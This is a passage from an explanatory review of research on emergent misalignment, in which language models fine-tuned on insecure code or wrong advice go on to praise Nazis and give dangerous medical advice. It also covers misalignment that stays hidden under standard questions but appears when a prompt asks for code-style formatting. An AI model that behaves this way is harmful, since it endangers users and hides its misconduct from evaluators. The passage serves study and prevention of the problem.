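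The experiment didn't include a model trained by SFT on good answers to the same conversations, so it can't show that rewards teach conduct better than demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of their experiments because it was quicker, and they report similar effects when using the same prompts in RL.

### Emergent misalignment

Bad examples can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, as the maths training did when it made models more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For instance, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

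*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how often it happened.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the user in each example requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed.

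Later experiments reproduced the effect in other models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scored answers to the eight selected questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
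| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code affects only some models this way. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. Reckless medical advice made all 12 models worse, though it is also closer in subject to the test questions, which were about harm.

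*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in GPT-4o after SFT on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not after SFT on correct advice about the same subjects. RL with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced the problem, so it is not specific to SFT.

### Why narrow examples spread

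The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and later training makes it favour a helpful assistant. The reasoning from the cheese example applies here. Suppose a malicious character would insert an unannounced flaw in half of its answers, and a helpful character would do so in 1%. Each answer with such a flaw then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the answer is little evidence of malice.

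Wang and colleagues found internal evidence for this using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues got similar results in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

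A second explanation, discussed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), is that any further fine-tuning can overwrite earlier safety training. This is a form of the forgetting described in the previous section, and it probably accounts for part of the decline in the two Qwen models, whose scores fell by 11 and 5 points after training on harmless code. But after training on insecure code, their scores were a further 21 and 30 points lower. Loss of safety training also cannot explain how Wang and colleagues produced strong misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had any.

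Costa and Vicente suggest that the model also gets worse at playing characters in general. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Much of the increase came from fine-tuning on code of any kind, so it is weaker evidence about misalignment.

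### Preventing and detecting it

Misalignment often appears late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs where training on insecure code caused misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. For medical advice, they found no stopping point that avoided misalignment and kept that much of the learning.

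Another remedy is to supply an innocent reason for the bad examples. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so learning from the examples requires less change to the model as a whole. This would also explain why training on insecure code requested for teaching did little harm.

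Wang and colleagues removed a model's measured misalignment by retraining it on only 200 harmless samples. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can remain even when the usual questions don't reveal it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions. Yet when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, as in code, 22.3% of them were misaligned.

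Models trained on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code gave misaligned answers much less often, 0.41% of the time with the same prompt. Inoculated models also became misaligned under some harmless system prompts, including one that told the model to be truthful. Even GPT-4.1 models trained on the control with a legitimate purpose gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with similar wording about preparing a class.

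Safety tests after fine-tuning should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data. For a coding agent, that means testing its conduct during a repository task, with the same tools and output format as in the demonstrations, as well as in ordinary conversation.
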